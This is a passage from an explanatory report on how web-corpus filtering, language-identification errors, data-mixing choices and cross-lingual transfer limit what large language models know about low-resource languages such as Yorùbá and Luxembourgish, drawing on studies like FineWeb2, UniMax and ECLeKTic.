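chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

Pages that share half their runs match about 5% of the time, those that share three quarters match 77% of the time, and those that share nine tenths almost always match. The pipeline keeps one page from each group of duplicates and records the group's size.

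Quality filters then removed pages that looked like junk, such as those that repeated the same words or had few lines ending in punctuation. A limit on average word length that suits English will reject good German text, whose words are longer, and good Chinese text, whose words are shorter, so the team set separate limits for each language, in most cases using its Wikipedia. The team also required every page to contain at least two of the language's most common words. Some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words appeared in their lists of common words, and the team had to correct for this.

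In a last step, which they call rehydration, they repeat some pages up to ten times, favouring those with a moderate number of copies on the web. Pages with no copies, or a huge number of them, were more often junk.

The following languages show how much remained at the end.

| Language | Words | Documents | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 589 billion | 699 million | 5,820 GB |
| Persian | 39.7 billion | 58.8 million | 305 GB |
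| Croatian | 6.6 billion | 6.2 million | 35.9 GB |
| North Azerbaijani | 3.9 billion | 7.3 million | 26.9 GB |
| Tamil | 1.9 billion | 5.5 million | 37.0 GB |

The Tamil and Croatian corpora take up about the same disk space, but the Croatian corpus has more than three times as many words, because Tamil letters need three bytes each and Tamil words tend to be long. Comparing languages by disk size therefore overestimates how much Tamil text there is.

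All five are still among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2. The corpus covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. Russian has about 700 million. Another 642 pairs have 100 documents or fewer, and many have fewer than 20. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* puts the combined share of African languages at less than 0.5% of FineWeb2's documents.

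The text that remains in the smallest corpora also covers a very narrow range of subjects. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because missionaries and Wikipedia editors are often the only people who put text in these languages online. The language identifier, GlotLID, adds to the problem because it was trained on Bible translations for many of these languages and so recognises that kind of text most easily. A model trained on such a corpus might be able to answer questions in a language about the story of Jonah, but not about who governs the region where people speak it.

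Penedo and colleagues tested the pipeline by training small models, each on a single language. In Arabic, the average score on a set of tests, where guessing scores 0, rose from 21.7 with language identification alone to 25.2 after all the steps. In French it rose from 18.3 to 23.6, although removing duplicates on its own lowered it slightly. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. In Indonesian, the second release of HPLT, a European collection, gave a higher score than FineWeb2, 22.4 against 20.3. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) has since described the third release. Corpora that speakers had built by hand for one language also sometimes did better than FineWeb2.

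Those results give little information about the smallest languages. The team could run such tests only in languages with enough text to train a model and enough test questions to score it. The lowest-resource languages they tested were Swahili and Telugu. For more than a thousand others, the pipeline uses settings that nobody has checked this way.

### How a small error rate fills a rare language's corpus

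Language identifiers can score very well in tests and still produce a corpus that is mostly in the wrong language, because rare languages make up a much smaller share of web text than of test data.

Take a crawl of 2 billion pages, of which 20,000, or 0.001%, are in a rare language. That is about the share of Quechua or Guarani. Suppose an identifier recognises 95% of these pages, and wrongly gives the rare language's label to only one in 10,000 of all the other pages. It then collects:

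- 19,000 pages that really are in the language (95% of 20,000)
- 200,000 pages that are not (2 billion divided by 10,000)

Only 8.7% of the resulting corpus is in the right language. In general, if *p* is the language's true share of pages, *r* the fraction of its pages that the identifier recognises, and *e* the rate at which other pages wrongly get its label:

share of the corpus in the right language = *rp* / (*rp* + *e*(1 − *p*))

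If the same identifier is tested on 1,000 pages in the rare language and 1,000 in others, it labels 950 of the first group correctly and mislabels an average of 0.1 pages from the second group as the rare language. In this test, 99.99% of the pages it labels as the rare language are in that language. An error rate like this hardly affects English, because the crawl has 800 million English pages and only 120,000 stray ones.

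To make the rare corpus 90% correct, the identifier would have to mislabel no more than about one page in a million. That is hard because the web is full of names, lists, product codes and bad spelling.

Real errors are less evenly spread than in this example and are concentrated among pairs of similar languages, such as Luxembourgish and German. Penedo and colleagues report that when a small language has a large close relative, pages in the larger language sometimes make up more than 90% of the small language's corpus.

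Their remedy is a second check with a list of words that are common in the language and rare in all others. A page with none of these words is probably in another language. Suppose the list keeps 90% of the genuine pages and 1% of the stray ones in the example above. The corpus shrinks from 219,000 pages to 19,100, of which 17,100, or about 90%, are in the right language. The check also removes 1,900 genuine pages, a serious loss for a language that has only 20,000.

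### Mislabelled corpora, then and now

In 2022 Kreutzer and colleagues published an audit of web-crawled corpora in a wide range of languages, which became the standard reference on mislabelled and unusable text. Philippy and colleagues, who cite the audit, found serious problems even in Luxembourgish data, although the language has a standard spelling and the support of a wealthy state. They took four public collections of English sentences paired with Luxembourgish translations, which developers use to train translation systems, and checked whether the translations were actually in Luxembourgish.

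| Collection | Main source | Not in Luxembourgish |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | Wikipedia | 0.8% |
| NLLB | the web | 21.4% |
| KDE4 | software menus and messages | 70.1% |
| CCMatrix | Common Crawl | 99.4% |

These judgements also came from a language identifier, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it is unlikely to have been wrong about nearly all of CCMatrix. CCMatrix has enough sentence pairs to look like a rich resource for Luxembourgish, but it contains almost no text in the language. In many of the pairs that did contain Luxembourgish, the two sentences were not translations of each other.

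Later pipelines have improved on this by using language identifiers that cover more languages and setting a separate minimum score for each language. Some developers also check the results by hand. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) hosts a version of *MADLAD 400*, which its page describes as a corpus of 419 languages that its makers audited. The corpus comes in a noisy version, filtered only by language identification, and a more filtered version that, according to the page, still has a fair amount of noise.

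FineWeb2's word lists also showed how much text in the wrong language remained in its pipeline despite a modern language identifier. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. The team filtered only these languages with the lists. In a manual check of three of them, the share of text in the right language rose by almost 30% in some cases. The lists were too strict for languages such as English-based pidgins, which share most of their words with English. To recover some of those pages, the team kept any whose web address contained the language's name or code, or ended in a matching country code.

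*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) is a new benchmark for language identification in 109 languages, built with the help of language communities. It uses real web pages because the clean sentences in older tests make identifiers look better than they are.

### Machine-translated pages

A page in the right language can still be poor training material if it was machine-translated. Thompson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such text makes up a large part of the web in low-resource languages. They looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages and found that the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be, which suggests machine translation. English is much less affected because it is usually the language these pages are translated from.

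No step in FineWeb2's pipeline checks for machine translation. A machine-translated page has the right common words, ordinary punctuation and sentences of normal length, and it does not duplicate any other page in its language. The language identifier may even give it a higher confidence score than a genuine page with a lot of slang and missing accents.

Small Wikipedias are especially exposed to machine translation errors because anyone can add articles, translation tools are free, and an edition may have only a few editors who know the language well enough to notice mistakes. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine-translated articles. Its main editor eventually asked Wikipedia's language committee to close it, and the committee agreed.

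Bad articles do more damage in a small Wikipedia edition than in a large one, because Wikipedia supplies much of the text in the smallest corpora, and FineWeb2 also uses it to set the standard for filtering other pages. If a language's Wikipedia consists largely of clumsy translations, the filters will be calibrated to that kind of text. A translation system trained on those articles may then produce more clumsy translations.

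Machine-translated text can still help with factual recall. A readable Yorùbá translation of an English article on photosynthesis exposes a model to those facts in Yorùbá when it would not otherwise have seen them in that language. But a translation can only pass on what the original contains, so machine translation can increase the number of Yorùbá pages about photosynthesis or American speed limits without adding any facts about Nigeria that were not already online in English.

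## How a language's share of training limits the facts a model learns in it

After filtering, developers of multilingual models have usually given small languages a larger share of the training tokens than their share of the available text. Because developers have no more text to add in these languages, they train on the same text several times.

### How developers set the language mix

The usual method raises each language's natural share to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If *qᵢ* is a language's natural share and *a* is the power, its share of training is:

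*pᵢ* = *qᵢ*ᵃ / (*q*₁ᵃ + *q*₂ᵃ + … + *q*ₙᵃ)

At *a* = 1 each language keeps its natural share, and at *a* = 0 every language gets the same share. Many papers instead report the "temperature", which is 1/*a*, so a temperature of 3.33 means *a* = 0.3.

A corpus of one trillion tokens might have one billion, or 0.1%, in a small language and the rest in one large language. Raising each share to the power *a* = 0.3 turns the small language's 0.001 into 0.126 and leaves the large language's 0.999 at almost 1. The small language's new share is 0.126 / 1.126, or 11.2%. A training run of one trillion tokens would then include 112 billion tokens in the small language. The corpus has only one billion, so the model would go over them 112 times.

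The result also depends on how many other languages there are, because the rule raises their shares too. If ten languages of equal size make up the other 99.9%, the small language gets only 2.5%, or about 25 passes. The table shows both cases, with some models that *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists as using each setting.

| *a* | Used for | Share with one other language | Passes | Share with ten others | Passes |
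|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | natural shares | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | mBERT, XLM-E | 0.8% | 8 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.5 | XLM | 3.1% | 31 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.3 | XLM-R, mT5 | 11.2% | 112 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 0 | equal shares | 50% | 500 | 9.1% | 91 |

All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. Google trained mT5 on mC4, a web corpus with 9.7 trillion characters of English, about 92,000 times as much as it has of Yorùbá, its smallest language. With *a* = 0.3, the model sees only about 31 times as much English as Yorùbá during training. According to Chung and colleagues, a one-trillion-token run with this setting repeats the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times.

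The natural shares also depend on earlier choices. When Chung and colleagues made their own version of mC4, they raised the minimum confidence score for language identification from 0.7 to 0.95. This removed about 6% of all documents but 86% of those in Welsh.

### Capping the number of passes

UniMax, the method that Chung and colleagues propose, limits how often any text can be repeated. The developer chooses a total training budget and a maximum number of passes over each language's text. The program then goes through the languages from the one with the least text to the one with the most and, at each one, divides the remaining budget equally among the languages still left. The language gets that equal share unless it would require more than the maximum number of passes, in which case the language gets the maximum.

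For example, suppose the budget is 100 billion tokens, the maximum is four passes, and there are four languages.

| Text available (billions) | Equal portion at this step | Four passes | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 38 | 240 | 38 |
| 500 | 38 | 2,000 | 38 |

The two largest languages get equal amounts of training, although one has eight times as much text as the other. In the earlier one-trillion-token example, a limit of four passes over its text would give the small language 4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of training, instead of 112 billion.

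Chung and colleagues compared the methods in models with up to 13 billion parameters. With *a* = 0.3 and no cap, the largest model overfitted on Yorùbá: it fitted the repeated text more closely while its predictions of new Yorùbá text got worse. The smallest of the three models they plotted overfitted only in a longer run. They saw no sign of overfitting with UniMax.

UniMax also led to better average scores on TyDi QA, a question-answering test in nine languages. English made up 47.7% of the training for a model that used natural shares and 1% for the UniMax model, yet the first model scored only about 1% better in English. The version of TyDi QA used in this comparison supplies the passage that contains the answer, so it tests reading rather than recall. The small gap therefore doesn't show that a 1% share is enough to learn the facts written in English.

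Their best average score, 82.2, came from allowing only one pass, but limits of five and ten passes scored nearly as well (81.5 and 81.8). In a training run of a trillion tokens, a one-pass limit would leave Yorùbá with only about 0.003% of the total, because its roughly 105 million characters in mC4 come to about 26 million tokens.

### When repeated text stops helping

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models on English text, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same data. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text held back from training. Up to about four passes, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

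They fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated corpus is worth. If *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* the number of passes after the first:

equivalent new tokens = *U* + 15*U*(1 − *e*^(−*R*/15))

For the small language with one billion tokens, this gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.5 billion |
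| 25 | 25 billion | 13.0 billion |
| 112 | 112 billion | 16.0 billion |

However long training goes on, its benefit cannot exceed that of 16 billion tokens, even if a developer makes 112 passes and so trains on 112 billion. The real benefit may be smaller, because the formula does not account for any harm from repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues saw some models trained for many passes, such as 44, get worse partway through training.

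Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, confirm that a second pass over a text is worth nearly as much as new text (87% to 102%), but find that the value then falls faster than the older formula implies. Repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, on average, after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300. In about a quarter of the cases where they could make the comparison, a model trained on several passes did worse than one trained on a single pass over the same text.

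They also found that larger models do best with fewer passes through the same amount of text. With one billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. This matters for languages like Yorùbá, where the amount of text grows slowly while developers keep building larger models.

However, all these figures come from runs that repeated the whole corpus. In a multilingual model, the small language is a small share of the training text and most of the rest is new, so the safe number of passes may differ. Chai and Xiong also mixed a repeated subset with new text, and found that concentrating the repeats on fewer samples made the loss worse. The closest evidence to the example of 112 passes is an English experiment with nearly the same numbers, by Hernandez and colleagues and cited by Chung and colleagues.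 It found that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times could do as much harm as halving the size of the model. The harm was to the model as a whole, so a developer who repeats a small language too often could make the model worse in the large languages too.

### Equal token counts, unequal content

So far the examples have treated a token as the same amount of text in every language, which it is not. One reason is the byte premium. Compare an English sentence with its Hindi equivalent:

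- Water is life
- जल ही जीवन है

Each has 13 characters, if one counts the spaces and the vowel signs that Hindi attaches to its consonants. The English sentence takes 13 bytes. In the Hindi sentence each letter and vowel sign takes three bytes, so with its three spaces it takes 33, about 2.5 times as many. (To get a reliable byte premium, one would average over a large amount of translated text.)

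The tokenizer can shrink or widen this difference. Suppose it has a token for every common English word but only for single letters and signs in Hindi. It would split the English sentence into 3 tokens and the Hindi one into 13. A million tokens would then hold about 333,000 such sentences in English and 77,000 in Hindi. A tokenizer built from more Hindi text would split the Hindi sentence into fewer tokens.

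Developers typically build the tokenizer from a sample with the same language mix as the training text. Chung and colleagues found that a more even mix gave the vocabulary more tokens for the scripts of smaller languages. So when a language has a low share, the model trains on fewer tokens in that language, and each token can also contain less text.

If the small language in the sampling example needs four times as many tokens as English to say the same thing, its one billion tokens hold only as much content as 250 million English tokens, and its 11.2% share of the training holds as much as a 2.8% share in English. UniMax avoids the tokenizer by counting characters, but this favours Chinese, which conveys more meaning per character. Shani and colleagues recommend adjusting the shares for bytes or information content, and conclude from their survey that gaps often shrink when researchers correct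 for such differences.

Languages with many word endings can pose a further problem. In English, the name "Ankara" stays the same in "in Ankara" and "from Ankara", while Turkish adds an ending to it (*Ankara'da*, *Ankara'dan*). If the tokenizer doesn't separate the name from the ending consistently, mentions of the city are spread over several token sequences, and the model trains on fewer examples of each.

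### How the number of documents affects recall

Even a count of content doesn't show which facts the text contains, so for *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to individual facts. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of mostly English text to find the people, places and things each document mentions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

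They then asked models trained on that text thousands of trivia questions. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. All the other models they tested showed the same pattern.

Their count is rough. When they checked 300 of the matching documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Questions about rare facts might also be harder. To test this, they measured people's accuracy on one of the question sets when given the relevant article. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the explanation.

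To test whether documents cause recall, they also picked 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every relevant document (about 30% of the training corpus), and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what remained. On questions that had had many relevant documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus. On rare facts the two models differed little, because even the model trained on the full corpus had not learned them. The test is good evidence that documents cause recall when there are many of them. It is much weaker evidence for facts with between one and a few dozen documents, where most facts in a small language would be.

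Collecting another English corpus would probably not fill the gaps in a model's knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts tended to be common or rare across five large text collections.

### How many exposures a fact needs

When researchers invent the facts a model is trained on, they know exactly how often each fact appears in the training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They then trained small models on these biographies alone. Because the details are random, a model can't work them out and has to store them. Each person's details amount to 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name, and researchers can calculate how many bits a model must have stored from the accuracy of its predictions.

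After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. This held for several designs and for models with between one million and half a billion parameters. After 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. At these rates, a model with one billion parameters could store the details of some 42 million people after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 21 million after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

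The number of times a model is exposed to a fact in training depends on both how often the text mentions it and how many passes the model makes over that text. One pass over a web crawl may contain a million mentions of the capital of the United States and only one of a town in Oyo State, in which case ten passes give the model ten exposures to that town.

Real corpora also contain a lot of text with nothing worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li added such junk until it made up seven eighths of the tokens, and found that it reduced the storage of rarer facts much more than that of common ones. The amount the model could store fell by a factor of 20 for facts with 100 exposures, 3 for facts with 300, and 1.3 for facts with 1,000.

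A model can use some of what it learns from English when it works in Yorùbá, so English text isn't equivalent to junk. But the experiment shows that the number of exposures a fact needs depends on the other text in the training data. It also suggests that labeling the useful text is a partial remedy. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

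*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the basic finding in several languages. The researchers invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted paraphrases of them into ordinary web text. In their main runs, each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language. When they trained models on one language at a time, accuracy was at chance level for facts that never appeared, then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, going from 20 exposures to 200 helps about as much as going from 200 to 2,000. The first few hundred mentions therefore raise accuracy far more than later ones, and they are the ones most likely to be missing in a small language.

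### Repeating a fact in the same words

Exposures matter, but an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), an earlier part of the same series, gives reason to doubt that repeating a small corpus is an easy way to supply them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, repeating the set 540 times. They then trained it on questions and answers about half the people and asked it about the other half.

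The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. When it was trained on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6%. When only the wording varied, it answered 41%.

The model's internal activity showed that it had learned to predict each detail in the single biographies from the ones before it, because the details always came in the same order. It had linked a person's employer to the combination of their birth date and university, but not to their name, so it could not answer a question that gave only the name.

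If the only Yorùbá article about a hospital appears 112 times in training, all 112 copies have the same wording. Accuracy is still unlikely to be as low as 9.7%. When some of the invented people had several biographies, the model also answered questions about those with only one more accurately, and real training data includes many well-documented people. Mixing questions and answers into the main training raised accuracy to 86.6% even with single biographies. Developers can also have a model rewrite scarce articles in several ways, as Allen-Zhu and Li recommend, but that model must write the language well.

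### Facts in twelve languages during OLMo's training

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fact's frequency in the training data predicts a model's recall of it across languages. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, a fully open model, and 1,197 facts, such as capitals, religions and birthplaces, in twelve languages, including English, French, Chinese, Catalan and Ukrainian. For each language, they counted the documents in OLMo's corpus that contained both names in a fact. They then tested the model on the facts at many points during training, up to about 1.7 trillion tokens.

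OLMo's score on the facts in English reached about 80% early in training, after 209 billion tokens, and hardly improved afterwards. Its scores in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off even sooner and much lower, while those in Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish, which share the Latin alphabet with English, kept rising.

At the end, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and its chance of recall was 0.93 across all languages. In Russian, OLMo recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. The pattern also held within each language, and it survived when Liu and colleagues left out facts whose names are spelled the same in two languages. (Those facts are a problem because a search for "France" and "Paris" finds English and French documents alike.)

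This correlation describes averages over many facts. Frequency was much worse at predicting whether OLMo would recall a particular fact in a given language. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the others. The table compares predictions from these thresholds with always guessing the more common outcome, using their counts without the identically spelled facts.

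| Language | Facts recalled | Frequency rule correct | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| French | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 53.3% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Catalan | 40.4% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Russian | 31.0% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

In Arabic the rule is right 82.5% of the time, but assuming that OLMo will always fail is just as accurate. The best threshold was 3,485 documents, and of the 210 facts OLMo recalled in Arabic, 209 were below it. Much of the 0.93 correlation may therefore come from differences between languages. Most of these facts are common in English and rare or absent in Arabic, and OLMo is good at English and bad at Arabic for many reasons. Liu and colleagues note that finding out when each cause operates would take experiments that change the training corpus.

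The researchers attribute most of the rare facts that OLMo did recall to cross-lingual transfer from English. These were mainly facts about names with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on or which religion someone has, along with musical instruments and the makers of products. In languages with a Latin alphabet, the rare facts it recalled were more varied and included citizenship. Some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, since there are only a few continents. Neither transfer nor guessing would help much with a question whose answer could be any of ten thousand names or dates.

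### Why a small corpus loses rare facts first

Suppose a small language has a thousandth as much text as English and covers the same subjects in the same proportions. A fact with a million mentions in English would have about 1,000 in the small language, which is plenty. A fact with 10,000 mentions in English would have 10. A fact with 100 would have 0.1 on average, so there is a 90% chance that the small language's corpus never mentions it.

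| Mentions in English | Expected mentions in the small language | Expected exposures after 112 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 112,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,120 |
| 100 | 0.1 | none, in nine cases out of ten |

Repeating a language's text during training multiplies the mentions a fact already has. This can help a model learn a fact that is mentioned ten times, especially if different people wrote those mentions, but it can't help with a fact that is never mentioned. The developer's choice of language mix therefore matters most for facts with a moderate number of mentions, while learning the rarest facts is limited by how much text exists.

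Far more facts are mentioned rarely than often. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, suggests that each model fails to retain most facts mentioned less often than a certain cut-off, and that this cut-off is lower for larger models. Li tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did not measurably outscore older ones of the same size, although smaller models have become much better at reasoning tests. Larger models usually also train on more text, which may explain part of their advantage.

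The largest models can now recall some very obscure facts. Li regularly asks new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 could all name real challenges from several years. Although the contest is local, it has detailed write-ups online in Chinese, a language with a huge amount of text. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

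Models are likely to know least about local institutions, people and events in places with low-resource languages, because these are rare in every language the model trains on. A Yorùbá speaker who asks how photosynthesis works may get an answer that the model learned from English, if transfer works. If they ask who runs a district hospital in Oyo State, the model can't fall back on English, because few English pages mention the hospital either. A Yorùbá corpus would probably mention it more often than the corpus's size suggests, since local people write about local things. But when most of a small corpus comes from the Bible and Wikipedia, it may contain no page that would mention the hospital. If one newspaper did report on it, the model has only one wording to learn from, and the report goes out of date when the director changes.

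This last step is an inference, because Kandpal and colleagues tested general trivia in English, Allen-Zhu and Li used invented people, and none of the twelve languages in the OLMo study has as little text as Yorùbá. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review research on rare facts in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and describe persistent failures on rare, cultural and time-dependent knowledge as still poorly characterised.

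## Why facts learned in one language are often unavailable in another

Current models fall well short of complete transfer between languages, although the strongest ones transfer many facts. The most tightly controlled experiment so far found almost no transfer of facts during pretraining. If transfer were complete, a model could use everything it had learned, whatever the original language, in every language it could read and write. A model trained on little Yorùbá text would then lack only the facts that do not appear in text in any larger language.

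### Facts that only one language records

The actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *ECLeKTic* to illustrate their test of whether models transfer knowledge between languages. Meister had an article in the German Wikipedia but in none of the eleven other editions they checked. A model probably learned about him from German pages, so it has to transfer that knowledge to answer a question asked in Korean about who dubs Pitt in German.

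Speakers of a small language need facts to transfer in both directions. A Yorùbá speaker may ask in Yorùbá about something the model learned from English text, or ask in English about a hospital that only a Yorùbá newspaper has covered. Transfer can't help if the model never learned the fact in any language.

Even among languages with plenty of text, some facts are written down in one language and not in others. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, searched recent edits to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali Wikipedias for facts missing from the English article on the same subject. They built about 12,000 pairs of questions from a sample of the edits, though some of these facts may appear elsewhere on the English web. A news provider in Luxembourg publishes in Luxembourgish, French and English, but Philippy and colleagues note that not every article appears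 in all three. Even reports of the same event can differ in content because they are written for different audiences.

### Luxembourgish as a favourable case

Luxembourgish is among the small languages best placed to benefit from transfer. It is closely related to German, borrows many words from French and uses the Latin alphabet. It also has a standard spelling, state support and more online text than almost any other language with so few speakers. Philippy and colleagues bring together several studies of Luxembourgish and argue that it shows roughly the most that transfer can do for a low-resource language.

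Large closed models are reportedly still noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in larger neighbouring languages, and often confuse it with German. In one study, researchers showed models a few worked examples before a task. The models did better when the examples had instructions in English, French or German and answers in Luxembourgish than when everything was in Luxembourgish. They could apply skills from the larger languages, but did so best when part of the prompt was in one of them.

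Another study tested ways to sort Luxembourgish texts by topic. The usual method first trains a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This training can be done in English and the model then used in other languages. The method worked poorly, whether the model was trained in English, French, German or Luxembourgish. A simpler exercise, training the model to recognise synonyms and translations from a Luxembourgish dictionary, gave better results. A model apparently needs some command of a small language before it can use there what it learned in a large one.

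These studies measure skills and fluency more than factual recall. Philippy and colleagues also call their upper bound a theoretical approximation, because they can't rule out that another small language does better.

### How ECLeKTic tests transfer

ECLeKTic covers 12 languages, including English, Hindi, Hebrew, Indonesian and Korean. From each language's Wikipedia, Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other eleven editions. They used Google's Gemini to write a question from the opening of each article. Human annotators discarded unsuitable questions and added context that foreign readers would need, such as specifying the Israeli version of "Survivor". The team translated the remaining 384 questions into all the other languages and had people check them.

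The model answers without any documents. Its overall score is the share of cases in which it is right in both the source language, where the article exists, and the target language. Of the questions it got right in the source language, its transfer score is the share it also got right in the target language. The table adds the model's accuracy in the source language, which is the overall score divided by the transfer score.

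| Model | Right in source language | Right in both (overall) | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 34.6% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

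Even the best of these models, all from 2024 or early 2025, failed to recall about a third of the facts when the language changed. The small models recalled few facts even in the original language.

The models could read across languages well enough. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the source passage in its original language and asked the question in another, its overall score rose to 94.3%. Telling it to use its knowledge of other languages raised the score by less than one point. Naming the source language raised it by about 7 points, and adding the article's original title raised it by about 13. The model therefore held some of the missing facts but needed a cue to retrieve them.

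Ki and colleagues found much the same with newer models and facts too recent for those models to have learned. They supplied the English article with the article containing the fact. The closed models did almost equally well whether the question was in English or in the language of the fact, while three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 points worse in English. But when the two articles contradicted each other, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. Web search can therefore make up for much of a model's failure to transfer facts between languages, but users may still get different answers in different languages.

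ECLeKTic assumes that if a topic has no article in a language's Wikipedia, the training data contains little about it in that language. This assumption will sometimes be wrong. A Korean fan site might mention Tobias Meister, in which case a model could answer correctly in Korean without transferring the fact from another language. Goldman and colleagues repeated the test with more popular articles and got similar results. All 12 languages tested have far more text than Yorùbá.

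### Recent models

A flaw in the transfer score affects comparisons between models. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in both German and Japanese. There is no gap between the languages, but when its German answer is right, its Japanese answer is still right only half the time, so the transfer score is 50%. A model that knows more facts reliably will score higher even if it transfers them no better.

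Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, propose a different measure. They ask every question ten times in each language and record the share of correct answers, *s* in the source language and *t* in the target languages. They then fit a line through zero:

*t* = *m* × *s*

The model's score is the slope *m*, which is 1 for a model with no gap. On ECLeKTic, GPT-OSS 120B got 25.4% right in the target languages, against 18.0% for GPT-OSS 20B, and its transfer score was also higher (61 against 53.5). Both have a slope of about 0.82, so the larger model knew more facts but was no better at recalling them in another language.

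Across 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4, Bajpai and colleagues found clear progress over time but only slow gains with model size within the Gemma 3 family. They conclude that transfer in small models is "not broken". Like the original score, though, the slope doesn't show whether a model transferred a fact between languages or learned it separately in each.

The amount of text in the target language seems to matter less for these questions than one might expect. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* separates ECLeKTic's target languages by how much text they have, using questions from high-resource source languages. GPT-5 scored 45.8% in high-resource target languages and 45.3% in the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.8% and 43.7%. (These scores are well below the transfer scores in the table, so the two studies probably calculated them differently.)

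### The effect of a shared script

A shared script matters much more. In Goldman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it could recall in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language in the same alphabet, but only 23.5% of those it could recall in Portuguese to Japanese. Although the perfect score rests on at most 16 questions, the wider pattern is better supported, since transfer was generally high among the seven languages that use the Latin alphabet.

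In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. After adjusting for question difficulty and how well each model reads each language, they found that sharing a script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 points on ECLeKTic and 13 on MultiLoKo. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference.

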